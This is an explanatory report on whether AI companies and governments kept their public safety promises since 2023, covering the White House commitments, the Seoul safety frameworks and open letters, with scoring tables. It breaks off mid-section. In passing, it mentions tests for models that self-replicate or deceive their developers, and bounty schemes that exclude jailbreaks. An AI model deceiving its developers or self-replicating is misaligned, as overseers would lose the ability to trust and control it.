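# Whether public AI safety promises and warnings were acted on: the record since 2023

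## What was promised and how follow-through is judged

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public promises about safety. Governments have signed declarations at international summits, and scientists, company employees and campaigners have published open letters calling for action. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company or government can break without legal penalty. A call to action is a public request that others do something, usually something the signers cannot do themselves.

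People who ask whether AI safety promises worked often combine three questions: whether the promised action happened, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the promise's wording had changed by the time it fell due. A company can do everything it promised even if the promise made no difference to its actions, so these terms need to be defined before any results are assessed.

### What companies and governments promised

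The White House collected the first large batch of promises on 21 July 2023, when seven companies agreed to the eight commitments in its *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish a report on each significant new model, prioritise research on societal harms, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. They gave no dates, and intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial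 Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple became the sixteenth the following July (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

The two groups that signed in 2023 agreed to slightly different texts. Where a commitment mentions particular models, the July text covers only those more powerful than any model then on the market, which included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A firm well behind the leaders could therefore keep releasing new models without owing a report under the July wording, but would owe one under the September wording for each significant advance on its own earlier work. Anyone scoring all the signatories together has to decide how to handle this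 difference.

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), in which they "resolve" to cooperate, support research and sustain a dialogue. Its only item with a date is that they look forward to meeting again in 2024. In *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), a smaller group of governments and AI companies also backed testing new models before and after release.

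At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a promise that was easier to check. They would publish a safety framework by the following summit, which France held in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and for responding if they are dangerous. It usually names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic had published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed before the Seoul meeting. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the full text in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, also commits the companies not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. It leaves them some room to change their approaches, which "may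 evolve" provided they explain the changes in public.

Four companies signed the Seoul commitments the week before the frameworks were due. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates the last additions to 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the new signatories as Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai. A compliance percentage can change considerably depending on whether the scorer divides by the sixteen earlier signatories or by all twenty.

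VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* stated that nobody could enforce the 2023 commitments. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises technology companies, noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that a company that breaks a public promise could still face the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under its powers against deceptive business practices. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul promises but told reporters that they would need regulation alongside them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

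### What the open letters asked, and of whom

The best-known call to action came before any of these promises. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Follow-through can be judged because the request specified an act, who should take it, and a minimum period, which ended on 22 September 2023. The institute marked that date in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

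Later letters vary a lot in how easily their requests can be scored. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)*, from a group of scientists, asks developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The 2025 statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Several 2026 appeals are much less specific, so it would be hard to settle whether they had been met. *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), from the former heads of government and Nobel laureates of The Elders, calls for urgency from governments; *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026),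 from unions and faith groups, calls for AI that serves people; and CMS's *We Must Act Now* (2026), from economists and executives, calls for everyone to prepare for upheaval.

A company that promises to publish a report and doesn't has broken a promise, whereas a government that ignores an open letter has turned down a request it never agreed to. Promises are also likely to score higher than letters, because companies choose their own promises and presumably favor things they already do or plan to do, while people write open letters because the addressee isn't doing what they ask. A gap between the two scores would therefore be little evidence of who is more sincere.

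Some documents fall between a promise and a call for others to act. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who have considerable influence over their companies. They say they turned to Washington because competition discourages any one company from slowing down alone, so the statement still counts as a call.

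The cyberdefence letter described in The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) is harder to judge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the letter, which urges AI labs to give hospitals and infrastructure providers their best models. As AI labs themselves, the three came close to making a promise, but the letter's call for government funding is still a request. It makes sense to score the two separately.

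More letters followed in the autumn of 2026, mostly about independent oversight. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares them side by side. The table lists the main promises and calls in date order.

| Date | Promise or call | Who signed | What they promised or asked | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute pause letter | 31,810 signatures | Asked labs to pause training beyond GPT-4, or governments to step in | Immediate start, for at least six months | None |
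| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety statement | Researchers and AI company heads | Asked the world to make extinction risk from AI a priority | None | None |
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments, first round | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Promised eight measures on testing, security and disclosure | None | None directly; possible FTC action |
| 12 September 2023 | White House commitments, second round | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability | Promised the same eight, for a different range of models | None | None directly; possible FTC action |
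| From September 2023 | Company safety frameworks | Anthropic, then OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others | Promised tests for severe risks, and stricter safeguards above thresholds | When a model reaches a threshold | None in the frameworks |
| 1 November 2023 | UK government Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand in 2024 | Promised cooperation on AI risks and research | Next meeting in 2024 | None |
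| 2 November 2023 | UK government testing statement | Ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies | Promised to collaborate on testing before and after release | None | None |
| March 2024 | Scientists' red lines statement, in AGORA | AI scientists from China and Western countries | Asked for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety | None | None |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments, in AGORA | 16 companies, later 20 | Promised a published safety framework, and no model above intolerable risk | Framework by February 2025 | None |
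| 26 July 2024 | White House commitments, third round | Apple | Joined the voluntary commitments of 2023 | None | None directly; possible FTC action |
| 22 September 2025 | Call for international red lines on AI | Over 200 prominent people and 50 organisations | Asked governments to agree on enforceable limits | End of 2026 | None |
| 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute superintelligence statement | 134,015 signatures | Asked for a conditional ban on superintelligence | None | None |
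| March 2026 | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Unions, faith groups and campaigners | Asked for AI that serves people | None | None |
| 27 March 2026 | The Elders appeal | AI leaders, Nobel laureates, former heads of government | Asked governments to manage AI urgently | None | None |
| 13 July 2026 | "We Must Act Now", in CMS | Over 200 economists, researchers and executives | Asked governments and businesses to prepare for economic upheaval | Immediate | None |
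| 28 July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,386 AI company employees by November | Asked the US government to back tools for pacing AI | None | None |
| 27 August 2026 | Cyberdefence letter, in The Irish Times | OpenAI and over 100 other companies and organisations | Asked labs to share their best models with defenders, and governments to fund defence | None | None |
| September 2026 | "Minimum Conditions", in Pielemeier | Over 200 evaluators, academics and civil society figures | Asked for standard, enforced conditions for outside evaluation | None | None |
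| October 2026 | "Trust Needs Evidence", in Pielemeier | 141 academics, officials, company staff and others | Asked for shared standards in independent evaluation | None | None |
| October 2026 | "Centering Human Rights", in Pielemeier | 84 academics, groups and experts, mostly from the global majority | Asked for inclusive, rights-centred oversight | None | None |

### Five possible outcomes

Once a promise comes due, its outcome falls into one of five categories. The same categories apply to requests, based on what the recipient did.

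- Done: the party did the whole thing, by the date if there was one.
- Partly done: the party did some of it, or did it late, or did it for some models and skipped others.
- Not done: the date has passed and the public record is good enough to tell that the party did not act.
- Rewritten before it fell due: the party changed or withdrew the wording first, so nobody can test the original.
- No public evidence: the promise fell due, and outsiders cannot tell what happened.

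Most of the promises in the table have no deadline, which makes it hard to judge one "not done". The scorer has to pick a cut-off date, and the company can always reply that it is still working on it. Conditional promises fit none of the five groups until their condition is met. For example, a company that pledged to withhold a model above some level of risk has nothing to withhold until it has such a model.

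Silence also means different things for different promises. If a company promised to publish a report and no report exists, the outcome is "not done". If it promised to guard its model weights against disloyal staff, it may be doing so and have good reason to keep the details private. The Seoul companies reserved the right to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial secrets. The Seoul text also allows a company to rewrite a promise if it publishes its reasons, so a permitted rewrite can still leave everyone who relied on the old wording with nothing to check.

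The same conduct can earn very different scores, depending on how the scorer treats promises that were rewritten or can't be traced. Suppose a company made twenty promises, all now due. It kept eight, partly kept two, broke two, rewrote three before they were due, and left no public evidence of what happened to the other five. With half a point for each partly kept promise, it has nine points. Counting the rewritten and untraceable promises as failures gives nine out of twenty, or 45%. Excluding both groups gives nine out of twelve, or 75%. If the scorer excludes only the five untraceable promises and holds the company to the original wording of the three it rewrote, the score is nine out of fifteen, or 60%. If the company kept to its new wording and the scorer gives full credit for that, the score rises to twelve out of fifteen, or 80%.

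### Follow-through and added effect

Follow-through is whether somebody did the promised or requested thing, by the date given if there was one. Added effect is the difference the promise or letter made compared with what would have happened without it. A promise can be kept in full and have no added effect. For example, the eighth White House commitment was to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, which companies selling AI to hospitals and laboratories already had strong commercial reasons to do. A letter could also change something without getting what its signatories asked for. The Future of Life Institute credited its pause letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". That is a claim about added effect, and nobody can check it by looking at whether labs paused.

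Follow-through is easier to measure than added effect because it depends only on what the company did, such as whether its framework was online by February 2025, though evidence of this may not always exist. Measuring added effect also requires knowing what the company would have done in the same months if it had never signed, which nobody can observe.

The obvious substitute is to compare companies that signed with companies that did not, but the kind of company that signs may have been more careful to begin with. To put invented numbers on it, say that 80% of signatories test their models for some danger and 50% of non-signatories do. If 70% of the signatories would have run the tests anyway, the gap of 30 points splits like this:

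80 − 50 = (80 − 70) + (70 − 50) = 10 + 20

Only 10 of the 30 points are an effect of signing. The other 20 reflect a difference between signatories and non-signatories that already existed. A list of who signed and who tested is not enough to work out the 70 percent of signatories that would have tested anyway. Comparing each company with its own past avoids the existing difference between the groups, but laws, rivals and the models themselves were also changing over the same years and could have affected testing.

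### Base rates and reference classes

To predict how institutions will treat the next promise or warning, a forecaster can start from how they treated earlier ones. The base rate is the share of similar past cases in which something happened, and the reference class is the set of past cases the forecaster chose as similar enough. For the chance that the US government grants the request in *Pacing the Frontier*, the reference class might be all open letters about AI, only those addressed to a government, or requests in any industry that came from the industry's own senior staff. If governments had granted two of ten requests in a broad class, the base rate would be 20%. If both successes were among the four cases most like this one, the base rate for those four would be 50%, but it would rest on very few cases. (These numbers are also invented.) I don't think any rule settles how narrow the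 class should be, so it helps to try more than one and see how much the answer changes. Famous cases are a poor sample because people forget the letters that led to nothing. A base rate of kept promises also depends on how the forecaster counted promises that were rewritten and those that left no public evidence.

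## Scoring companies against their 2023 White House promises

The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept the commitments they signed in 2023 and 2024, so outsiders have had to check. Wang, Huang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored all sixteen signatories on what each company had published by 31 December 2024, and the average score was about 53%. That figure is the share of promises for which the researchers found good enough evidence in the companies' own documents, so the share actually kept could be a good deal higher or somewhat lower.

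### From eight commitments to 480 judgements

The commitments mix specific actions with general statements about why those actions matter, and they don't define how much a company must do to keep them. To score them, Wang and colleagues turned each of 30 excerpts from the text into a yes-or-no question, called an indicator. The table lists the eight commitments and the average score they give for each.

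| Commitment | What companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders test models for misuse, societal harm and national security dangers | 3 | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | Exchange information about risks with companies and governments, and join a forum on safety standards | 4 | 53% |
| 3. Model weight security | Store weights securely, limit who can reach them, and watch for insider threats | 3 | 23% |
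| 4. Third-party reporting | Offer rewards to outsiders who find flaws, and include AI in existing reward schemes | 2 | 34% |
| 5. Watermarking and provenance | Mark AI-generated audio and images, build tools to detect them, and work on shared standards | 4 | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish each model's abilities, limits, suitable uses, risks and test results | 7 | 64% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, and protect children | 4 | 55% |
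| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, train workers and students, and help citizens understand AI | 3 | 35% |

The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, making 480 judgements in total. They began with each company's main documents, such as blog posts, technical reports and usage policies. They then used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for anything they had missed, and read the results. They accepted only material that the company itself had released, which ruled out leaks, journalism and outside analysis.

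Where an indicator concerned a specific model, the researchers assessed the company's flagship at the end of 2024. They did this to handle the difference in scope between the July and September 2023 texts, but the approach doesn't suit every company. Microsoft, for example, lost points over the report on Phi-4, a small model that the wording Microsoft signed arguably did not cover.

Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117 and agreed on a score for each. Two people who each answered "yes" at random 53% of the time would agree on about half the items, so the 75.6% rate is less impressive than it sounds. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording and to uncertainty about how they apply to each company.

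### Red-teaming, indicator by indicator

The first commitment has three indicators. A company gets a point on one of them if its own staff test its models in areas including misuse, societal risks and national security. Seven companies got this point. Salesforce had reported nineteen internal exercises but did not get the point because it had not said which risks they covered.

Another indicator covers outside testing. The White House text calls for a detailed testing regime that uses independent experts for every major release. Eight companies passed, including Cohere, which passed because it had taken part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023. IBM had hired an outside company to test its Granite models but failed because it gave no details of how the testing worked. Joining a public event does not seem to be better evidence of a detailed regime than hiring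 testers.

The remaining indicator is whether the testing covers every danger on the White House's list: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the model's use of tools and other systems; self-replication; and societal harms such as bias. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point. Google did not because it had not described tests of tool use. Yet the published reason for Anthropic's point mentions national security, weapons of mass destruction, and trust and safety, but not tool use or self-replication.

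That makes 17 out of 48 possible points, or 35%. Another pair of equally careful scorers could easily have awarded a few points more or fewer.

### Who scored well

The average score in the published paper by Wang and colleagues is 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results. It is 53% in an earlier abstract and 52% in the abstract on the conference proceedings page. The figure to use is 53.3%, because the individual scores in the paper's table add up to 256 out of 480 points.

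| Signing group | Company scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13.3% |

Apple had five months between signing and the cut-off, while every other company had at least fifteen. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies that signed in July 2023 did better because the commitments were closer to how they already worked.

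The researchers also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. This nearly repeats the comparison by signing date, because the forum's six members are the July 2023 group without Inflection, which scored like a September company. Membership also raised scores directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators. Those two indicators added 6.7 percentage points to each member's score, which is only a small part of the gap.

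Model weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17%, with eleven companies at zero, but its tables give 22.9%, with ten at zero. The difference is due to Palantir, which is listed among the companies with zero but gets all three points in the tables because, as far as the researchers knew, it didn't develop frontier models. Those three points raise the total from 8 out of 48 to 11. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two of the three points for work they had described.

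At the other extreme, watermarking averaged 92%, mostly because half the companies had no flagship model that made audio or images and automatically got all four points. The eight companies with such models still averaged about 84%. Apple got no points because it announced that it would label AI-generated images but provided no evidence that it did.

### How far the average could move

Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. A company that kept the other seven without disclosing it would have scored zero on them, despite breaking no promise. Corporate climate targets are similarly hard to score when a firm never reports the outcome.

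The researchers also gave some zeros for published material they judged inadequate. According to the reasons printed beside Apple's scores, they found no relevant evidence for 14 of its 26 zeros and inadequate evidence for the other 12. They occasionally seem to have overlooked evidence. For example, they record no relevant evidence that Amazon used outside red-teamers, but a later entry for Amazon cites a company report of external red-teaming.

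Suppose that half of all the zeros hide real compliance. There are 224 zeros, so this adds 112 points:

(256 + 112) / 480 = 76.7%

That is probably too generous, because 40 of the zeros come from the public reporting commitment, where a company that publishes nothing has not kept its promise. Halving only the other 184 zeros gives 72.5%. Nobody knows whether half is close to right, but the calculation gives a sense of how much the result depends on how silence is treated.

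Other scoring choices would lower the average. The researchers gave 32 automatic points for watermarking and three to Palantir for weight security. Leaving out those 35 judgements brings the average to just under 50%. The researchers were generous in a few other cases too, but these are harder to count. The average also depends on how many indicators each commitment has. Public reporting has seven and third-party reporting only two, so a company gains much more from a thorough model report than from a good reward scheme. If all eight commitments count equally, the average is 49%.

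| Way of counting | Points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 256 of 480 | 53.3% |
| Every commitment weighted equally | Average of eight commitment scores | 49% |
| Without 35 points given because a promise did not apply | 221 of 445 | 49.7% |
| Half of all zeros counted as kept | 368 of 480 | 76.7% |
| Half of zeros counted as kept, except in public reporting | 348 of 480 | 72.5% |

None of these versions corrects for companies that describe their conduct too favourably. The researchers accepted what companies published about themselves. Every ten points not supported by a company's real conduct raise the average by about two percentage points. The researchers also gave a company credit for a helpful step even when it was also doing something that undermined that step. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations,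 although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Vague promises can also produce misleading zeros. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the researchers decided that it covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact. OpenAI also missed the point for empowering its trust and safety team because the researchers found no mention of a team called "trust and safety", although the company had a board committee on safety and security.

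### Why the scores cannot show added effect

The researchers scored each company once, after it had signed, and scored no companies that had not signed, so there is nothing to compare the 53% with.

Some points clearly went to work that companies had begun before they made the promises. Meta got two points under the eighth commitment, one for a university partnership on climate change and one for a free course on deep learning. The evidence cited for both dates from 2022, the year before the White House announced the commitments. Meta may well have kept this commitment, but it cannot have started either project because of it.

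All sixteen companies reported what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market incentives, since a company selling a model needs to tell customers what it is good for.

Someone could perhaps use archived web pages to score the companies on the same indicators as of early 2023, but this would still miss anything the companies did without publishing it.

### Asking the companies, and asking their critics

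In July 2024, a year after the first seven companies signed, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked them what they had done. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the article, Heikkilä found evidence of progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, and of investment in safety research, but less on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. Hindi (2024), in *Hickok*, reports that Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan, told the magazine that companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI.

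Wang and colleagues write that their results largely agree with Heikkilä's, but for the six companies that replied, their table shows the opposite pattern on several commitments. Those companies average 83% on information sharing, 81% on public reporting and 75% on third-party reporting, but only 67% on red-teaming. One likely reason is that companies get full credit on the indicators for having a scheme or belonging to a forum, while a journalist asking about progress wants to know what the scheme or forum has achieved.

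Critics quoted in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a 2024 report by the AI policy publication Transformer, made a similar complaint. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies' safety work for the site AI Lab Watch, judged that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta rewarded outsiders for finding flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. All three received at least one point for these schemes under the yes-or-no scoring.

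Stein-Perlman told Transformer that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks partly because they understood that the scheme had expanded to include them. Both accounts agree that Microsoft and Meta had not shown that they test for self-replication. Meta's spokesperson replied that the company tests for autonomous cyber abilities, which could be an early sign of the same danger.

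The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, rated a different set of promises in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). These came from an accord that 27 companies signed in February 2024 to limit deceptive AI content in elections. The report drew on the companies' answers to a US senator, their updates on the accord's website, and their replies to the center's own questions. About 85% of the companies gave the senator some information, but fewer than half responded on either of the other two occasions.

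The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) gave ratings of "not met" only for missing information, never for a finding that a company had broken a promise. Companies that sent no report accounted for 65.5% of these ratings, and promises that a company left out of its report accounted for the other 34.5%. Anthropic, for instance, got one for leaving public education out of its letter to the senator. On the same promise, Google got "partially met" for a brief website update and "met" for a longer letter that mentioned €25 million for media literacy.

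The center rated a promise "not applicable" when a company's products gave it no way to keep the promise, as with several promises signed by the chip designer Arm. That seems fairer than an automatic pass, which makes a company look as if it had done something.

Its letters to companies that had signed the White House commitments asked about those promises too, although the published review rates only the elections accord. The replies, which the Brennan Center (2025) released, make it possible to test some of the zeros:

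- Inflection scored zero on weight security. It told the center that it encrypts its weights and allows only authorised staff with extra background checks to handle them.
- Stability AI scored zero on internal red-teaming, but reported having started an internal programme in June 2024, six months before the researchers' cut-off.
- Amazon, which scored zero on external red-teaming, described working with other companies to develop tests for weapons risks and model deception.

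The center checked none of these company claims, but they make it plausible that companies had kept some of the promises on which they scored zero. Inflection also said it was still "exploring ways" to bring in independent teams to evaluate its models, which supports one of its zeros. It admitted that it had no formal watermarking system, although it had received full marks for watermarking because its flagship models made no audio or images.

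Palantir answered that most of the commitments were aimed at companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on, and that developing them was not its business. Microsoft answered only about elections.

### Writing promises that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations, and the difficulties with their own scores support all of them. They want future commitments to state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. Two scorers would then have less room to disagree about whether a board committee counts as an empowered safety team.

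They also want promises tailored to each company, or at least to its role in making and distributing AI. Palantir could then make promises about how it deploys other companies' models, and scorers wouldn't have to grade it on protecting weights it doesn't have. A separate set of White House commitments in 2024, on image-based sexual abuse, did some of this by giving Meta and Microsoft different obligations.

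The paper's last recommendation is that companies should have to publish evidence, for example in a report on each promise six months after signing. It praises Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments beside what it has done about each. Such reports would reduce the number of unexplained zeros. If they also described what companies did before signing, researchers could begin to measure how much the promises changed what companies did. Because the reports would still be the companies' own accounts, the Brennan Center argues for independent audits, paid for from a common fund to which signatories contribute.

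The scores do not cover anything companies did after 2024. Later evidence covers some individual promises but does not score them. According to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Google was applying its SynthID watermark to all its generative products before the elections, and its Gemini chatbot could recognise the mark in uploaded images, video and audio. Anthropic still offered no models that generate images, video or audio, so it would again receive full marks for watermarking under the 2024 rules.

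In June 2026, campaigners were still asking technology companies for regular public evidence. Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) called for periodic transparency reports and a commitment to the elections accord for future elections, though it acknowledged that some companies might already have suitable policies.

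## Counting and grading the safety frameworks promised in Seoul

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Twelve of the twenty companies that eventually signed have published one, and ten probably did so on time. Only six of the twelve frameworks contain both the thresholds and the promises to stop that the Seoul text calls for.

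The companies promised to set thresholds and to withhold any model they could not keep below them. Under the full text on AGORA, they also promised to explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. They had to say how they would keep risks below the thresholds and what they would do if a model reached one. The text adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so a company that published vague thresholds on time kept only part of its promise.

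### Who published, and when

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the twelve existing frameworks and the signatories that have none. Most of the exact dates below come from a March 2026 copy of the list in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. The approximate dates are based on file names and on each company's place in METR's list, which seems to be in order of publication.

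| Company | Signed | First framework | Out by 10 February 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 | Yes, before signing |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 | Yes, before signing |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | May 2024 | Yes, before signing |
| Magic | February 2025 | Probably by September 2024 | Yes, before signing |
| Naver | May 2024 | By 3 February 2025 | Yes |
| Meta | May 2024 | 3 February 2025 | Yes |
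| G42 | May 2024 | Between 3 and 8 February 2025 | Yes |
| Cohere | May 2024 | Between 3 and 8 February 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | 8 February 2025 | Yes |
| Amazon | May 2024 | About 9 February 2025 | Probably |
| xAI | May 2024 | Draft in February 2025, final version on 20 August 2025 | Draft at most |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | By March 2025 | Unclear |
| IBM | May 2024 | Summary of its existing AI governance | No |
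| Samsung | May 2024 | Framework for AI that runs on devices | No |
| Inflection | May 2024 | None | No |
| Mistral | May 2024 | None | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None | No |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | May 2024 | None | No |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | None | No |
| 01.ai | February 2025 | None | No |

Magic had probably published its safety framework by September 2024. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reports that four companies had published frameworks by then and that another thirteen had signed in Seoul. That makes seventeen companies, but only sixteen had signed at that point, so one of the four must have been a non-signatory. It was most likely Magic, which comes fourth on METR's list and did not sign until February 2025.

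| Group | Published by now | Published on time |
|---|---|---|
| Original sixteen | 10 (63%) | 9 (56%) |
| Four that joined in February 2025 | 2 (50%) | 1, or 2 with Nvidia |
| All twenty | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%), or 11 (55%) with Nvidia |

It would be a mistake to divide the twelve frameworks by the sixteen original signatories, because Magic and Nvidia were not among the sixteen.

xAI is the hardest company to place. The draft that METR examined has a file name dated 20 February, ten days after the summit opened, though xAI may have released an earlier copy. The company set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed it, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The Future of Life Institute (2025) dates the final version to 20 August, more than six months after the summit. Someone who accepts a draft could reasonably score xAI as on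 time or ten days late. The count above treats it as late because xAI itself regarded the draft as unfinished.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) leaves IBM and Samsung out of its count of twelve companies, though a footnote describes their documents as responses to the Seoul commitments. IBM summarised how it already governed AI, without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers AI on devices. Counting both would raise the total from twelve to fourteen of twenty, or 70%. Including IBM seems too generous, since the companies had promised a framework "focused on severe risks".

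The remaining six companies have published nothing that METR counts as a safety framework. One of them, Inflection, had mentioned its framework publicly in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), where co-founder Reid Hoffman looked forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" in Paris.

No more companies appear to have published frameworks since early 2025. METR's December 2025 update lists the same twelve companies as before, and the Future of Life Institute had found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai by 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. But companies that already had frameworks have kept revising them. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 later in the year. If one of the missing companies publishes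 a framework now, that will be weak evidence that it acted because of the Seoul promise, since California has begun to require frameworks from large developers. xAI (2025) already presents its latest framework as complying with the California law.

The dates also suggest what the promise changed. Signing in Seoul cannot explain the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) dates to before the commitments. It cannot explain Magic's either. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the week or so before the summit that served as the deadline, and that cluster is hard to explain without the deadline. Some of them might have published eventually anyway, but the promise very probably affected when they did.

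### What the frameworks contain

METR checked each framework for nine common elements. Three of them correspond closely to the central Seoul promises: capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. In the December 2025 update, nine frameworks had thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, had all three.

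The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, had earlier graded the original sixteen signatories, nine days after the deadline, and found that ten had failed to fulfil every component of the promise. That also leaves six, but METR's six include Meta, which The Midas Project named among the ten. METR recorded whether a framework contained a given kind of statement, and Meta's does say that the company will stop development if it can't reduce a critical risk. The Midas Project judged whether the statements were good enough.

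The Midas Project gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic and an F to six companies. The number of original signatories without a framework on METR's list is also six, so the F grades may mostly reflect missing documents. The Midas Project also found vague and incomplete risk thresholds in every company's policy, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing specific dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

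The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which makes 780 separate judgements. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas:

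- identifying risks
- analysing risks and setting limits on them
- reducing risks
- governing the whole process, for example through audits and board oversight

Each criterion has a checklist. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 25% if it addresses the subject partially, 50% if it addresses it moderately but with important gaps, and so on up to 100%. A phrase such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers produced the first scores, and two others reviewed all of them for consistency. The table shows the frameworks' overall scores beside METR's findings from December 2025.

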